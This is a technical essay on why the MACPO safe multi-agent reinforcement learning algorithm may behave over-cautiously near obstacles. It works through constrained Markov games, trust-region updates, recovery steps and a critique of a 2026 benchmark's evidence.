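# Why trust-region constrained policy optimisation can be overly conservative near safety boundaries in multi-agent control

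## Safety limits in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what it does, and shifts over time towards actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm under a limit. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. This makes safety harder because two agents that are each careful on their own can still collide.

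Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) is a standard algorithm for multi-agent reinforcement learning with safety limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues designed it for cooperating agents, such as separately controlled limbs of one simulated robot (*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, 2021). It changes the agents' behaviour in small steps, each within a "trust region", the range of new behaviours close enough to the current one for estimates from recent experience to stay reliable. Researchers disagree about how it goes wrong. One group has seen MACPO agents retreat towards corners to avoid obstacles, while others find that methods of this family exceed their safety limits. Whether either criticism is fair depends on what the limit covers and how much caution is too much.

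### Three robots and two obstacles

A small simulated task called Formation illustrates the vocabulary. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare several safe methods, including MACPO. Three robots move on a plane with two obstacles. They must get past these and form a triangle in a set area without hitting an obstacle or one another. Each robot controls its own acceleration along two axes, and an episode (one attempt at the task) lasts 50 steps.

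A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action it could take. In practice the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The three robots' policies together form the joint policy, π.

At every step, the environment returns a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and a separate *cost*, which measures harm. In Formation, the reward is minus the robot's distance from its target, so the best possible reward is zero. The cost is 10 on any step when a robot overlaps an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

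To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards in an episode, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward at the last of the 50 steps counts for about 61% as much as one at the first. The average of this sum over random starts and random actions is the *expected discounted return*, J(π). Replacing the rewards with costs gives the policy's expected cost.

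Learning also needs a finer signal, one that rates single actions. Let V(s) be the return to expect from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to the policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average choice in that state. Costs also have advantages, but a positive cost advantage means the action is worse than average. For example, when a robot is close to an obstacle, accelerating towards it has a positive cost advantage.

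The algorithm starts without V or Q, so it trains a second neural network, called a *critic*, to predict V from experience. It then computes advantages from those predictions and the recorded rewards and costs. MACPO trains one critic for the team's reward and separate cost critics for each agent. An agent's information about danger therefore comes through a learned prediction, which can be wrong.

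While the robots learn, the algorithm can train the critics on information from the whole team, such as the full state and every robot's actions. After training, each robot acts only on the information available to it. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this arrangement as the most common one in the field.

### The constrained Markov game

The formal model behind MACPO is the *constrained Markov game*. It consists of a set of agents, the states and actions open to them, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function R that the whole team shares, and for each agent i one or more cost functions C with a *cost limit* c for each. The problem is to find the joint policy that solves

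$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_j^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_j^i(s_t, a_t^i)\Big] \le c_j^i \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and cost } j.$$

In the Formation example, $i$ indexes the three robots, and each robot can have a single cost, for touching obstacles. A joint policy is *feasible* if it satisfies every inequality. The *slack*, $c_j^i - J_j^i(\pi)$, is the distance left to the limit, and it is negative when the policy breaks the limit.

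The cost of agent i at a given step depends on the state and on that agent's own action, but the other agents' actions help determine the state. If robot 1 swerves across robot 2's path, robot 2 incurs no cost at that step but may hit an obstacle three steps later. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light and causes hazards for other traffic further on. Each robot's expected cost therefore depends on the joint policy, even though the limit is set for that robot alone.

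The model is still in use, with variations. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, defines it in almost the same terms. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) replaces the separate limits with one cost budget per episode that the whole team shares.

### Forbidden places and infeasible policies

It is easy to picture the safety limit as a fence around each obstacle, but MACPO's constraint is of a different kind.

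The *forbidden region* is a set of physical states. In Formation, it contains every state in which a robot overlaps an obstacle. The infeasible set is a set of policies, each of which is a complete rule of behaviour for all three robots. Whether a policy is infeasible depends on an average over everything that might happen when the robots follow it. MACPO constrains the choice of policy, and its update contains no map of the obstacles and no minimum distance from them. An obstacle's shape influences the robots only through the costs the robots have incurred and the cost critics' estimates based on those costs.

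The claim that MACPO agents treat obstacles as larger than they are is about the physical map, but the algorithm restricts policies. The claim therefore needs a mechanism connecting the two.

A further set of states lies between the safe and the forbidden. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a car that has to brake before an obstacle. At some combinations of speed and distance the car has not yet hit anything, but no amount of braking will save it. Formation's robots also have momentum, so the same holds for them. A robot moving fast has to begin turning well before it reaches the obstacle's edge, and an observer who looks only at positions could mistake this necessary margin for timidity. (Yang and colleagues call states "feasible" or "infeasible" as well as policies, which is a separate use of the word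 from the one in the constrained Markov game.)

### A limit on the average and a limit on every state

The inequality in the constrained Markov game restricts an average. A *state-wise constraint* is stricter because it requires every state the agents visit to be safe. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue that many real requirements have this stricter form. Their examples are a self-driving car that must not collide and a robot that must not let go of a glass until the glass is over a stable surface. A good record on other occasions does not make up for one failure in either case. Li and Azizan (2024) make the same criticism of MACPO in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*.

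Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two requirements are. Take one robot in a setting like Formation, hold the other two fixed, and give the robot a cost limit of 1. Its target is 2 units away. Suppose it has a choice of three policies:

- The shortcut runs close by an obstacle and reaches the target in 20 steps at a steady pace. In one episode out of ten, the robot clips the obstacle for a single step, at step 10.
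- The detour goes wide, takes 30 steps and never touches anything.
- Under the waiting policy the robot stays where it started for all 50 steps.

A contact at step 10 has a discounted cost of 10 × 0.99^10, or about 9.04. It happens in a tenth of episodes, so the shortcut's expected cost is about 0.90. Adding up the discounted distances gives the returns.

| Policy | Return | Episodes with a contact | Expected cost | Slack |
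|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −19.7 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Detour | −28.2 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Waiting | −79.0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

All three policies are feasible in the constrained Markov game. The shortcut has the best return, so an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would choose it, even though it hits the obstacle in one of every ten episodes. Under a state-wise constraint, the shortcut is infeasible and the detour is the best feasible policy.

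If costs are never negative, lowering the limit on expected cost to zero in principle rules out any contact, so the two requirements coincide. But Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero or below can lead to poor reward. The original MACPO experiments on simulated walking robots used limits of 0.2, 1 or 5, depending on the robot.

The choice of requirement also affects how researchers score a method. Wang and colleagues formulate their problem with a state-wise constraint and report a violation rate, the share of 100 test episodes that contain at least one violation. By that measure the shortcut scores 10%, although it complies with the limit MACPO's own formulation would set. (A perfect score is not quite proof of safety either. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without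 a contact.)

### What "hard" means

MACPO is often said to enforce "hard" constraints. Gu and colleagues, who introduced both algorithms, use the word to distinguish it from MAPPO-Lagrangian, whose safety awareness they call "soft". MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts cost from the objective with an adjustable weight, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh some cost at a given moment. When MACPO updates an agent's policy, it considers only candidates whose estimated cost is within a set limit, even if others have a higher estimated reward.

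The estimate is the weak point because it comes from data that the current policy produced, and the new policy will visit somewhat different states. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure satisfies the limits at every iteration, but computing that version exactly is impractical for large problems. The working algorithm approximates several quantities, and they acknowledge that this can produce an infeasible policy. When this happens, MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. They also let training begin from unsafe policies, which break the limit from the outset.

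For the single-agent method that MACPO extends, there is a formula for how bad an overshoot can be. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that after an update the expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here d is the cost limit and δ is the KL radius, which caps how far one update may move the policy. The term ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0065, the values Gu and colleagues used for their walking robots, the second term is about 1,129 × ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the bound would allow an overshoot of about 11 in experiments whose limits ran from 0.2 to 5. Actual overshoots may be far smaller than this worst case, but a bound this loose does little to rule out violations.

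### Measuring excessive caution

A policy is *overly conservative* if it gives up reward that another policy could earn while meeting the same safety requirement. The amount is measurable. For a policy π that meets requirement K,

$$\text{loss}_K(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \text{ meeting } K} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

In the table, the waiting policy is overly conservative under either requirement. It loses 59.3 against the shortcut under the average limit and 50.8 against the detour under the state-wise limit. The detour is overly conservative only under the average limit, where it loses 8.5. It loses nothing if every state must be safe. A claim that a policy is "too cautious" is therefore incomplete unless it names the requirement, and I think leaving it out is a real risk when comparing methods that researchers built for different requirements.

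The best compliant policy is rarely known in a task like Formation, but researchers can measure the shortfall against the best known policy that meets the requirement. This gives a lower bound on the loss, since a better compliant policy may exist. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, no method beat the reward of HAPPO, an algorithm with no safety limit, but HAPPO violated the constraints and so can't be used for this comparison. The gap between HAPPO and MACPO combines the reward given up to meet the constraints with any loss from excess caution on MACPO's part.

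A policy with low cost or unused slack is not necessarily too cautious. The detour and the waiting policy have the same expected cost and slack, yet one robot reaches its target and the other never moves. Slack is wasted only if using it would increase reward, and the best route is often a safe one. In the original experiments, MACPO's costs fell to zero or nearly zero, well within the limits, while its reward was often higher than that of IPPO, which has no safety limit.

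Distance from an obstacle is also a poor measure of conservatism unless one knows where the cost begins. In the original MACPO tasks, a walking robot incurs a cost within 1.8 metres of a wall, and a running robot incurs one within 9 metres of a moving obstacle, so keeping that distance is part of the requirement. In Formation, the basic cost starts only at overlap, but Wang and colleagues also record a second, continuous cost that keeps falling as a robot moves further from the obstacles. A robot trained to reduce this second cost would benefit from backing away even when it is already safe.

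Wang and colleagues plot a training score that combines the task term and the collision penalty, so a low score can mean either that the robots stay far from their targets or that they keep crashing. Measuring how much performance is lost to caution requires looking at the task term on its own and checking safety separately.

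## How MACPO updates each agent as the cost limit nears

MACPO extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the single-agent method of Achiam and colleagues. In each round of both methods, agents act under their current policies, and the algorithm then uses that experience to choose the next policies.

The idealised version of MACPO, for which Gu and colleagues proved a guarantee, barely changes the agents' policies when any agent is close to its cost limit. The practical version omits the terms the proof depends on, which makes it much less conservative.

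### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

To know for certain what a new policy would cost, one has to run it, which is exactly what a safe algorithm should avoid doing with a dangerous policy. CPO gets around this with an estimate. It starts from an exact identity, which holds for any two policies:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_{\text{new}}},\, a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

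Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy π, and d is the distribution of states that a policy visits, with later steps discounted. The expected cost changes by the total extra cost of the new policy's actions, compared with the old policy's average, over the states the new policy reaches.

CPO has no data yet on the states a candidate policy would visit, so it estimates the cost using the states the old policy visited. This estimate is called the *surrogate*. It is accurate for very small policy changes because it has the same value and slope as the true cost at the current policy. The error grows as the policies move apart. Suppose a robot passes north of an obstacle and a candidate policy turns it slightly further south at every step. The surrogate scores each turn as if the robot were still on its old path, but the turns add up, and the robot soon reaches places where there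 is little old data.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. The researchers added a penalty based on this divergence to the estimated cost and subtracted one from the estimated reward. If the starting policy is feasible, the resulting update never lowers reward or breaks the limit.

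"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) does not use the guaranteed update, because its penalties are steep when the discount factor is close to 1 and it was expected to take "too-small steps in practice". CPO instead drops the penalties and puts a fixed cap, the KL radius δ, on the average divergence between the old policy and the new one. This allows larger steps, but CPO loses the strict guarantee and keeps only a loose bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit.

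### One agent at a time

Each agent's update changes the conditions under which the others act, so MACPO updates the agents one after another, in a new random order each round.

For reward, each agent takes account of what the agents before it have just changed. This works because the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into one term per agent. For three robots updated in the order 1, 2, 3,

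$$A(s, a^1, a^2, a^3) = A^1(s, a^1) + A^2(s, a^1, a^2) + A^3(s, a^1, a^2, a^3)$$

Each term is the extra return from one robot's action, given the actions of the robots before it. If every robot in turn chooses a policy that makes its own term positive on average, the team's estimated reward rises. The working algorithm accounts for the earlier robots' updates by reweighting the data. If robot 1's new policy makes a recorded action twice as likely, that record counts double when robot 2 estimates its reward gradient.

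MACPO does not correct the cost surrogate in this way. It calculates each agent's cost surrogate from that agent's new policy and the other agents' old ones, so robot 2 estimates its risk of hitting an obstacle as if robot 1 had not just changed course. The version of MACPO with guarantees explicitly allows for this, but the practical version does not.

### The version with a guarantee

The allowance comes from a lemma of Gu and colleagues. Let π be the current joint policy and π̄ the new one. For cost j of agent i,

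$$J_j^i(\bar\pi) \;\le\; J_j^i(\pi) + L_j^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu_j^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu_j^i = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a^i} |A_j^i(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term on the right is the agent's current expected cost, and L is the surrogate for how its own new policy changes that cost. The last term bounds the surrogate's error. For each of the n agents, it takes the difference between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most, then multiplies the sum of these differences by ν.

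The coefficient ν is very large. In the simulated robot tasks of Gu and colleagues, an unsafe step has a cost of 1, so assuming a maximum cost advantage of 1 is modest. With γ = 0.99, ν is then 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or 39,600. An agent with a slack of 5 is limited to a total divergence of 5 / 39,600, or about 0.00013, unless it offsets some of this by lowering its own surrogate cost.

If a robot draws its acceleration from a bell curve of fixed width, a divergence of 0.00013 lets the centre of the curve shift by about 1.6% of one standard deviation. With a slack of 0.2, the permitted shift is about 0.3%.

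The guarantee has to protect every agent from every other agent's update, so each agent's radius depends on its teammates' slack. When every agent has one cost, the radius for the agent in position h of the random order is

$$\delta^{h} = \min_{l \neq h}\left[\frac{\text{slack}_l - L_l}{\nu_l} - \sum_{u<h} D_u\right]$$

where L_l is the change in surrogate cost that agent l has already made this round (zero if its turn has not come) and D_u is how far an earlier agent has moved. The agent with the least room therefore sets the pace for everybody else.

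Suppose two of the three Formation robots have plenty of slack and robot 3 is exactly at its limit. Any robot that comes before robot 3 in the order gets a radius of zero, so its policy can't change. Each of the other two comes before robot 3 in half of all possible orders, so its policy stays fixed in those rounds. Robot 3 can still change its own policy if doing so lowers its surrogate cost by enough to offset the penalty on the movement. Robots later in the order can then use only the slack that robot 3 has freed. If robot 3 frees 0.01, they get a radius of at most 0.01 / 39,600, or about 0.00000025.

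If two robots are exactly at their cost limits, the whole team stops learning permanently. Whichever of the two updates first gets a radius of zero because the other is at its limit. It therefore frees no slack, so the other also gets a radius of zero. No policy changes, and the next round starts from the same policies. This happens regardless of physical distance, so even a robot on the far side of the plane with nothing near it stops learning.

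The proof also needs a feasible starting policy. If one robot is already over its limit, the formula gives its teammates a negative radius, which no policy can satisfy.

Designers of later methods have worried about this extreme caution. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method with its own performance guarantee, and lists keeping local updates from being "overly conservative" as one of three main challenges. Yaodong Yang co-authored both this paper and the MACPO paper.

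With a radius of zero, a robot's policy stops changing, but the robot keeps acting as it did before, including driving past obstacles if it already did so. The guarantee could stop a team from improving, but it doesn't explain why robots would abandon a route they already take and retreat to a corner.

### The version that runs

Running the guaranteed version exactly would require checking every possible state for the largest divergence between two policies, but a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states. The journal version of the MACPO paper, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023), describes the working algorithms as "approximations to the theoretical solution".

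As an approximation, MACPO replaces the largest divergence over all states with the average over visited states and caps that average at a fixed δ, so the radius no longer depends on any agent's slack. It also drops the ν terms from both the reward objective and the cost constraint.

MACPO then simplifies what is left so that a computer can solve it quickly. Let x be the change in the weights of one agent's policy network. The agent solves

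$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top x \le \text{slack}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vector g is the gradient of the reward surrogate, so it gives how fast estimated reward rises as each weight increases. The vector b is the equivalent gradient for cost. The update uses these vectors to approximate reward and cost as linear functions near the current policy. The matrix H describes how strongly each combination of weights affects the agent's action probabilities, so the last expression is a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. CPO uses the same form for its single agent, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents MACPO's update this way.

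Gu and colleagues set δ to 0.0065 for their simulated walking and running robots and to 0.001 for robot arms. The table compares 0.0065 with the value the guarantee would allow an agent that has no cost and so has the whole limit as slack. As before, the largest cost advantage is assumed to be 1.

| Robot | Cost limit | Radius under the guarantee | Radius in the experiments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
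| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.00013 | 0.0065 | 51 |
| ManyAgent Ant | 1 | 0.000025 | 0.0065 | 257 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 0.0000051 | 0.0065 | 1,287 |

These ratios understate the gap because the guarantee limits how much the policies differ in the state where they differ most, while the practical cap limits only the average difference across states. A policy can therefore change by far more than δ in a few states.

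In practical MACPO, an agent whose teammate is at its cost limit has the same KL radius as any other agent, so the extreme caution of the guarantee cannot by itself explain how the algorithm behaves. If practical MACPO is too cautious near obstacles, the cause must lie in the cost limit, the fixed radius, or the estimates of g, b, H and slack.

A fixed radius can reduce a team's performance even without a cost limit. HATRPO, the multi-agent trust-region method that MACPO extends, has no safety constraint. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026) divided the total divergence unevenly among agents, and each of their two methods for doing so raised final performance by more than 22.5%. Some of the reward that MACPO gives up may therefore be lost because every agent has the same cap, rather than because of the safety constraint, but experiments without a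 cost limit can't show how much.

### A worked update

The problem has a solution that fits on one line:

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}(g - \mu b)$$

λ scales the step to keep it within the trust region, and μ is a weight on cost. When the cost limit does not restrict the step, μ is zero and the agent pursues only reward. Otherwise, μ is just large enough to keep the estimated cost within the limit. CPO and MACPO recompute both values in every update, so μ does not build up from past violations.

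(In practice H is too large to invert. A policy network with 5,000 weights would have an H with 25 million entries, so both algorithms approximate the product they need with an iterative procedure, the conjugate gradient method.)

Suppose one robot's policy has only two weights. Raising the first makes the robot pass closer to an obstacle, which adds 1 to reward and 1 to cost per unit of change. Raising the second makes it drive faster over open ground, which adds 0.2 to reward and nothing to cost. The reward gradient is therefore g = (1, 0.2), and the cost gradient is b = (1, 0). If H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, the step can be at most √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1 long.

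| Slack | Step | Weight on cost, μ | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.098, 0.020) | 0 | +0.098 | +0.102 |
| 0.02 | (0.020, 0.098) | 0.96 | +0.020 | +0.040 |
| 0 | (0, 0.100) | 1.00 | 0 | +0.020 |
| −0.05 | (−0.050, 0.087) | 1.12 | −0.050 | −0.033 |
| −0.2 | (−0.100, 0) | recovery step | −0.100 | −0.100 |

With a slack of 0.2, the robot can take the full step towards higher reward without reaching the limit. The formula reduces to the step of TRPO, an algorithm without safety limits that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains. The update would be the same if the slack were 100. The practical algorithm starts to change the step only when the slack falls below 0.098, the cost that a full step would add.

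Below that point, the step changes direction to stay within the cost limit. At a slack of 0.02, the update uses up the remaining slack by letting the robot pass a little closer to the obstacle, and nearly all the rest of the step goes towards making it drive faster over open ground. At zero slack, the update only makes the robot drive faster over open ground. The robot still gains 0.020 per update, about a fifth of what it gained with ample slack, whereas the guaranteed version could leave it unable to improve.

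Neither the smaller gain nor the loss of 0.033 at a slack of −0.05 is excess caution. A robot at its limit would break it by moving closer to the obstacle. A policy with a slack of −0.05 is already over its limit, so some of its reward came from running a risk that the problem forbids. The predicted change in reward stays positive for slight violations and turns negative only when the slack falls below about −0.02.

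The trust region does hold the robot back here. At a slack of −0.05, the robot must use half of its permitted step length to reduce cost, which limits how much it can make up elsewhere. A KL radius of 0.0325 would let it break even in the same update. With a radius of 0.00125, it would have to use the whole step to reduce cost and would lose 0.050. A small radius mostly delays the robot's progress, because it can recover the loss in later updates as long as the safe direction stays open.

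### Recovery steps and the line search

At a slack of −0.2 no permitted step can reach the limit, since the largest possible reduction in cost is 0.1. MACPO then takes a recovery step:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

The robot moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest. In the example, this update loses 0.100 of reward and leaves a slack of −0.1. A second such update brings the robot to the limit. If the gradients stayed the same, it would then need ten updates, each gaining 0.020, to regain the 0.2 of reward it had lost.

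A recovery step isn't obviously too cautious, because it applies only when the violation is larger than one update can fix. By the agent's own estimate, its cost is still at or over the limit after the step. Behaviour also doesn't jump suddenly where recovery begins. Achiam and colleagues chose the recovery direction because the ordinary update approaches it as the part of the trust region that meets the cost limit shrinks to nothing. A small KL radius does trigger recovery sooner, because short steps can correct only small violations.

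All of these steps rely on linear approximations, so both algorithms check a proposed step against the recorded data before accepting it. If the step fails, they shorten it and try again, a procedure called backtracking line search. *Second Order Algorithms* documents the CPO line search in OmniSafe, a software library of safe learning algorithms. By default, the search allows 15 attempts with a decay factor of 0.8.

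The published descriptions differ on which steps the line search should accept. In CPO, Achiam and colleagues use the search to enforce the constraints. The MACPO pseudocode of Gu and colleagues accepts the first step that "improves the sample loss" and satisfies the constraints. If the loss is the negative of estimated reward, the two rules conflict in the fourth row of the table. CPO's rule would accept the step, which is predicted to lower reward by 0.033, but MACPO's rule would reject it. Shortening the step would not help, because half the step still lowers reward by 0.016 and leaves the robot over its limit.

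The pseudocode does not specify what happens next. The robot might keep its old policy and continue to break the limit, or it might take a recovery step and lose 0.100 instead of 0.033. OmniSafe's line search takes the size of the violation and a number for the type of update as inputs, which would let a programmer drop the reward test whenever the policy is over its limit. Two programs called MACPO could therefore differ noticeably in how cautious they are where caution matters most.

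### When the estimated cost is wrong

So far the robot has known its slack exactly, but in practice it has only an estimate. Suppose the true slack is 0.02 and the robot overestimates its cost by 0.07. It then acts on a slack of −0.05, and a predicted reward gain of 0.040 becomes a predicted loss of 0.033. In this case the robot is too cautious, because it gives up reward to fix a violation that doesn't exist.

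Errors of that size can easily occur. Gu and colleagues ran 16 simulations in parallel with episodes of 1,000 steps, so each batch of 16,000 steps contained 16 episodes. If the estimate is a plain average over those episodes, one extra unsafe step early in one of them adds about 0.06. Four such steps add 0.25, more than the entire limit of 0.2 for the Ant robots, so a single stumble could make an otherwise safe agent appear to need a recovery step.

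Chance can just as easily make a robot underestimate its cost. If its true slack is −0.05 and it underestimates its cost by 0.07, it would act on a slack of 0.02 and move closer to the obstacle, ending 0.07 over its limit.

A temporary overestimate does little lasting harm. Suppose a robot exactly at its limit overestimates its cost by 0.2 for two rounds. It takes two steps like the one in the last row of the table and loses 0.2 of reward. Once the estimate is correct again, the robot has 0.2 of slack and can recover the reward in two updates.

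A constant overestimate does more damage, but the damage is still limited. With a permanent error of 0.07, the robot with a true slack of 0.02 loses 0.033 in the first update. After that, its estimated cost is exactly at the limit, and it gains 0.020 in every later update, the same as with a correct estimate. The error has the same effect as setting the cost limit 0.07 too low. Robots would keep retreating only if the overestimate kept growing or there were an error of another kind.

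One candidate is an error in the direction of the cost gradient. Suppose the robot's cost critic wrongly assigns cost to driving faster over open ground, so that the estimated b is (1, 0.2), the same as g. Every change predicted to raise reward is then also predicted to raise cost. At zero slack the robot can gain nothing, although a safe gain of 0.020 is available. With an estimated slack of −0.05, it loses 0.050 instead of 0.033. This is closer to treating an obstacle as larger than it is, because the robot avoids harmless behaviour as well as risky behaviour.

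In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues guarded against approximation errors by adding to the cost the predicted probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This enlarged the dangerous area, because a robot incurred some cost just for being near the edge of the safe region. In one set of tasks, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a safe region narrower than the circle, so reward and safety conflicted at the boundary. In another, it collected apples among bombs. CPO still drove the cost it was constraining almost directly to the limit in every experiment, so the robots used nearly all the risk that the enlarged cost allowed.

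## The case that MACPO is too cautious

Achiam and colleagues' CPO robots used nearly all the risk they were allowed. By contrast, Wang and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR that MACPO agents retreated to corners in Formation.

The paper says in its main results that MACPO's "hard trust-region style update" gives "strong violation rejection" but "tends to be overly conservative". An appendix with pictures of the robots' paths adds that MACPO tends to "overestimate the obstacle region", and that its agents therefore often retreat towards corners instead of heading efficiently for their targets.

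These remarks attribute the robots' retreat to MACPO treating obstacles as too large and to its trust-region update. The evidence that the robots retreat is much better than the evidence for either explanation.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, EPI, which constrains states instead of average cost. They designed it for agents that make decisions at irregular intervals. The original tasks advance the simulation by a fixed 0.1 units of time per step, so the team rewrote the tasks to accept steps of any length.

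Formation is one of six tasks in which simple round agents move on a plane. In Corridor, three agents must get past two large walls. In Line, three agents pass two obstacles and form a straight line. In Target, two agents pass one obstacle to reach fixed positions. The remaining two tasks have no obstacles, so the agents only have to avoid each other. The study also includes simulated walking and running robots with walls in their way.

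EPI was compared with five other methods. MACPO was the trust-region method. MAPPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian put an adjustable weight on cost. EPPO is an earlier method of the same type as EPI. CBF learns a "barrier function" that marks out a safe set of states, and tries to keep the agents inside that set.

Training on Formation lasted 30,000 episodes of 50 steps, or 1.5 million steps. The results are averages over random seeds 113 to 120, or eight runs if each seed was used once. Wang and colleagues measured safety by the violation rate over 100 test episodes, so a robot that grazes an obstacle once counts the same as one that spends the whole episode inside it.

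They present the comparison in three ways:

- Learning curves show how each method's training score changes.
- Scatter plots have one point per method, with task cost on one axis, constraint violations on the other, and bars for the standard deviation. The best place to be is the lower left.
- A set of key frames shows the robots' paths in Formation under EPI, EPPO and MACPO.

(By "task cost" Wang and colleagues mean a measure of poor task performance, such as distance from the target. It is separate from the safety cost that MACPO constrains.)

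In the key frames, EPI's robots move smoothly round the obstacles and reach their targets. EPPO's robots sometimes avoid the obstacles but often get stuck in poor solutions, and MACPO's robots retreat. Wang and colleagues report that EPI has nearly the lowest task cost and violations in every scenario on the scatter plots. Their description of MACPO implies few violations but a higher task cost. They give no table of results and no number for MACPO in the text, so readers can only estimate from the plots how much higher its task cost is.

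### Why a retreat is a serious fault

The best argument that MACPO is too cautious is that EPI's robots reached their targets in the same task, with the same obstacles, so a safe route existed. A policy that never touches an obstacle satisfies both a state-wise constraint and any cost limit of zero or more. If EPI's robots never touched an obstacle, MACPO's robots were overly conservative under either requirement.

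Retreating can greatly reduce a robot's return. In the earlier example, the robot starts 2 units from its target and moves 0.1 units per step. If it backs away to a corner 3 units from the target and stays there, its return is about −113, compared with −79 if it never moves and −28 if it takes the wide detour and avoids all contact.

A retreat is also harder to justify than a pause. A robot that stops short of an obstacle may need room to brake, or may be letting a teammate pass. But Formation's reward falls with distance from the target, so a robot that backs into a corner and stays there lowers its own reward. Either it has barely learned the task or something other than the reward is pushing it away.

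### What the pictures and scores leave open

The corner behaviour appears in key frames from a single task. Wang and colleagues write that it happens "often", but they don't report how many episodes or training runs ended that way, so the frames might show a typical episode or an unusually clear one. They also show no matching frames for Corridor, Line or Target, where a retreat would be just as easy to see.

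There are also none for MAPPO-Lagrangian, which would be the most useful comparison because it optimises the same rewards under the same kind of safety limit, but without MACPO's constrained trust-region step. If its robots also ended up in corners, the trust region would be an unlikely cause, but the case against MACPO's update would be much stronger if they drove past the obstacles to their targets.

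The idea that MACPO enlarges obstacles is an inference from the robots' paths. MACPO stores no map, so any enlargement would have to be in its cost critics' predictions. Plotting those predictions over the plane would show whether high values extend far beyond the obstacles' real edges. Another test would be to compare how close the robots come to an obstacle with the distance they need to brake. Wang and colleagues report neither. A robot that stays in a corner might have a cost critic that predicts high costs everywhere, or it might have an accurate cost critic and a policy that is poor at reaching the target.

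The learning curves can't show whether MACPO is too cautious, because the training score combines the distance from the target and the collision penalty. A robot that is far too timid can therefore score almost the same as a reckless one. The robot that retreats to its corner without touching anything scores about −145 over 50 steps, and a robot that drives straight to its target but spends 12 steps overlapping an obstacle scores −141.

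The scatter plots are better evidence because they show violations separately, though it is not entirely clear what the other axis shows. Wang and colleagues use "cost" for the distance term alone, but they also define a "total episode cost" that includes the collision penalty. The plots probably use the distance term, but if they use the total, a high value could again reflect either distance or collisions.

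The researchers also write that CBF keeps violations reasonably low but "tends to be conservative". They attribute this to errors in the slope of the learned barrier function, which can distort the set of states CBF treats as safe. CBF relies on that barrier for safety, not on a constrained trust-region step. MACPO and CBF, two of the five rivals, were therefore both too cautious in this test, supposedly for different reasons. The tasks, or the way the researchers adapted the rivals to them, may have made both methods more conservative than usual.

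### The MACPO that Wang and colleagues ran

The phrase "hard trust-region style update" does not distinguish the trust region from the cost constraint, which are separate parts of the algorithm. To find out which one makes the robots retreat, one could change the KL radius while keeping the cost limit fixed, and then do the reverse.

Wang and colleagues ran many such tests on EPI. They removed and reweighted its loss terms, removed its reformulation of the constraint, added noise to the simulation and changed the time step. None of their experiments varied MACPO's KL radius or cost limit.

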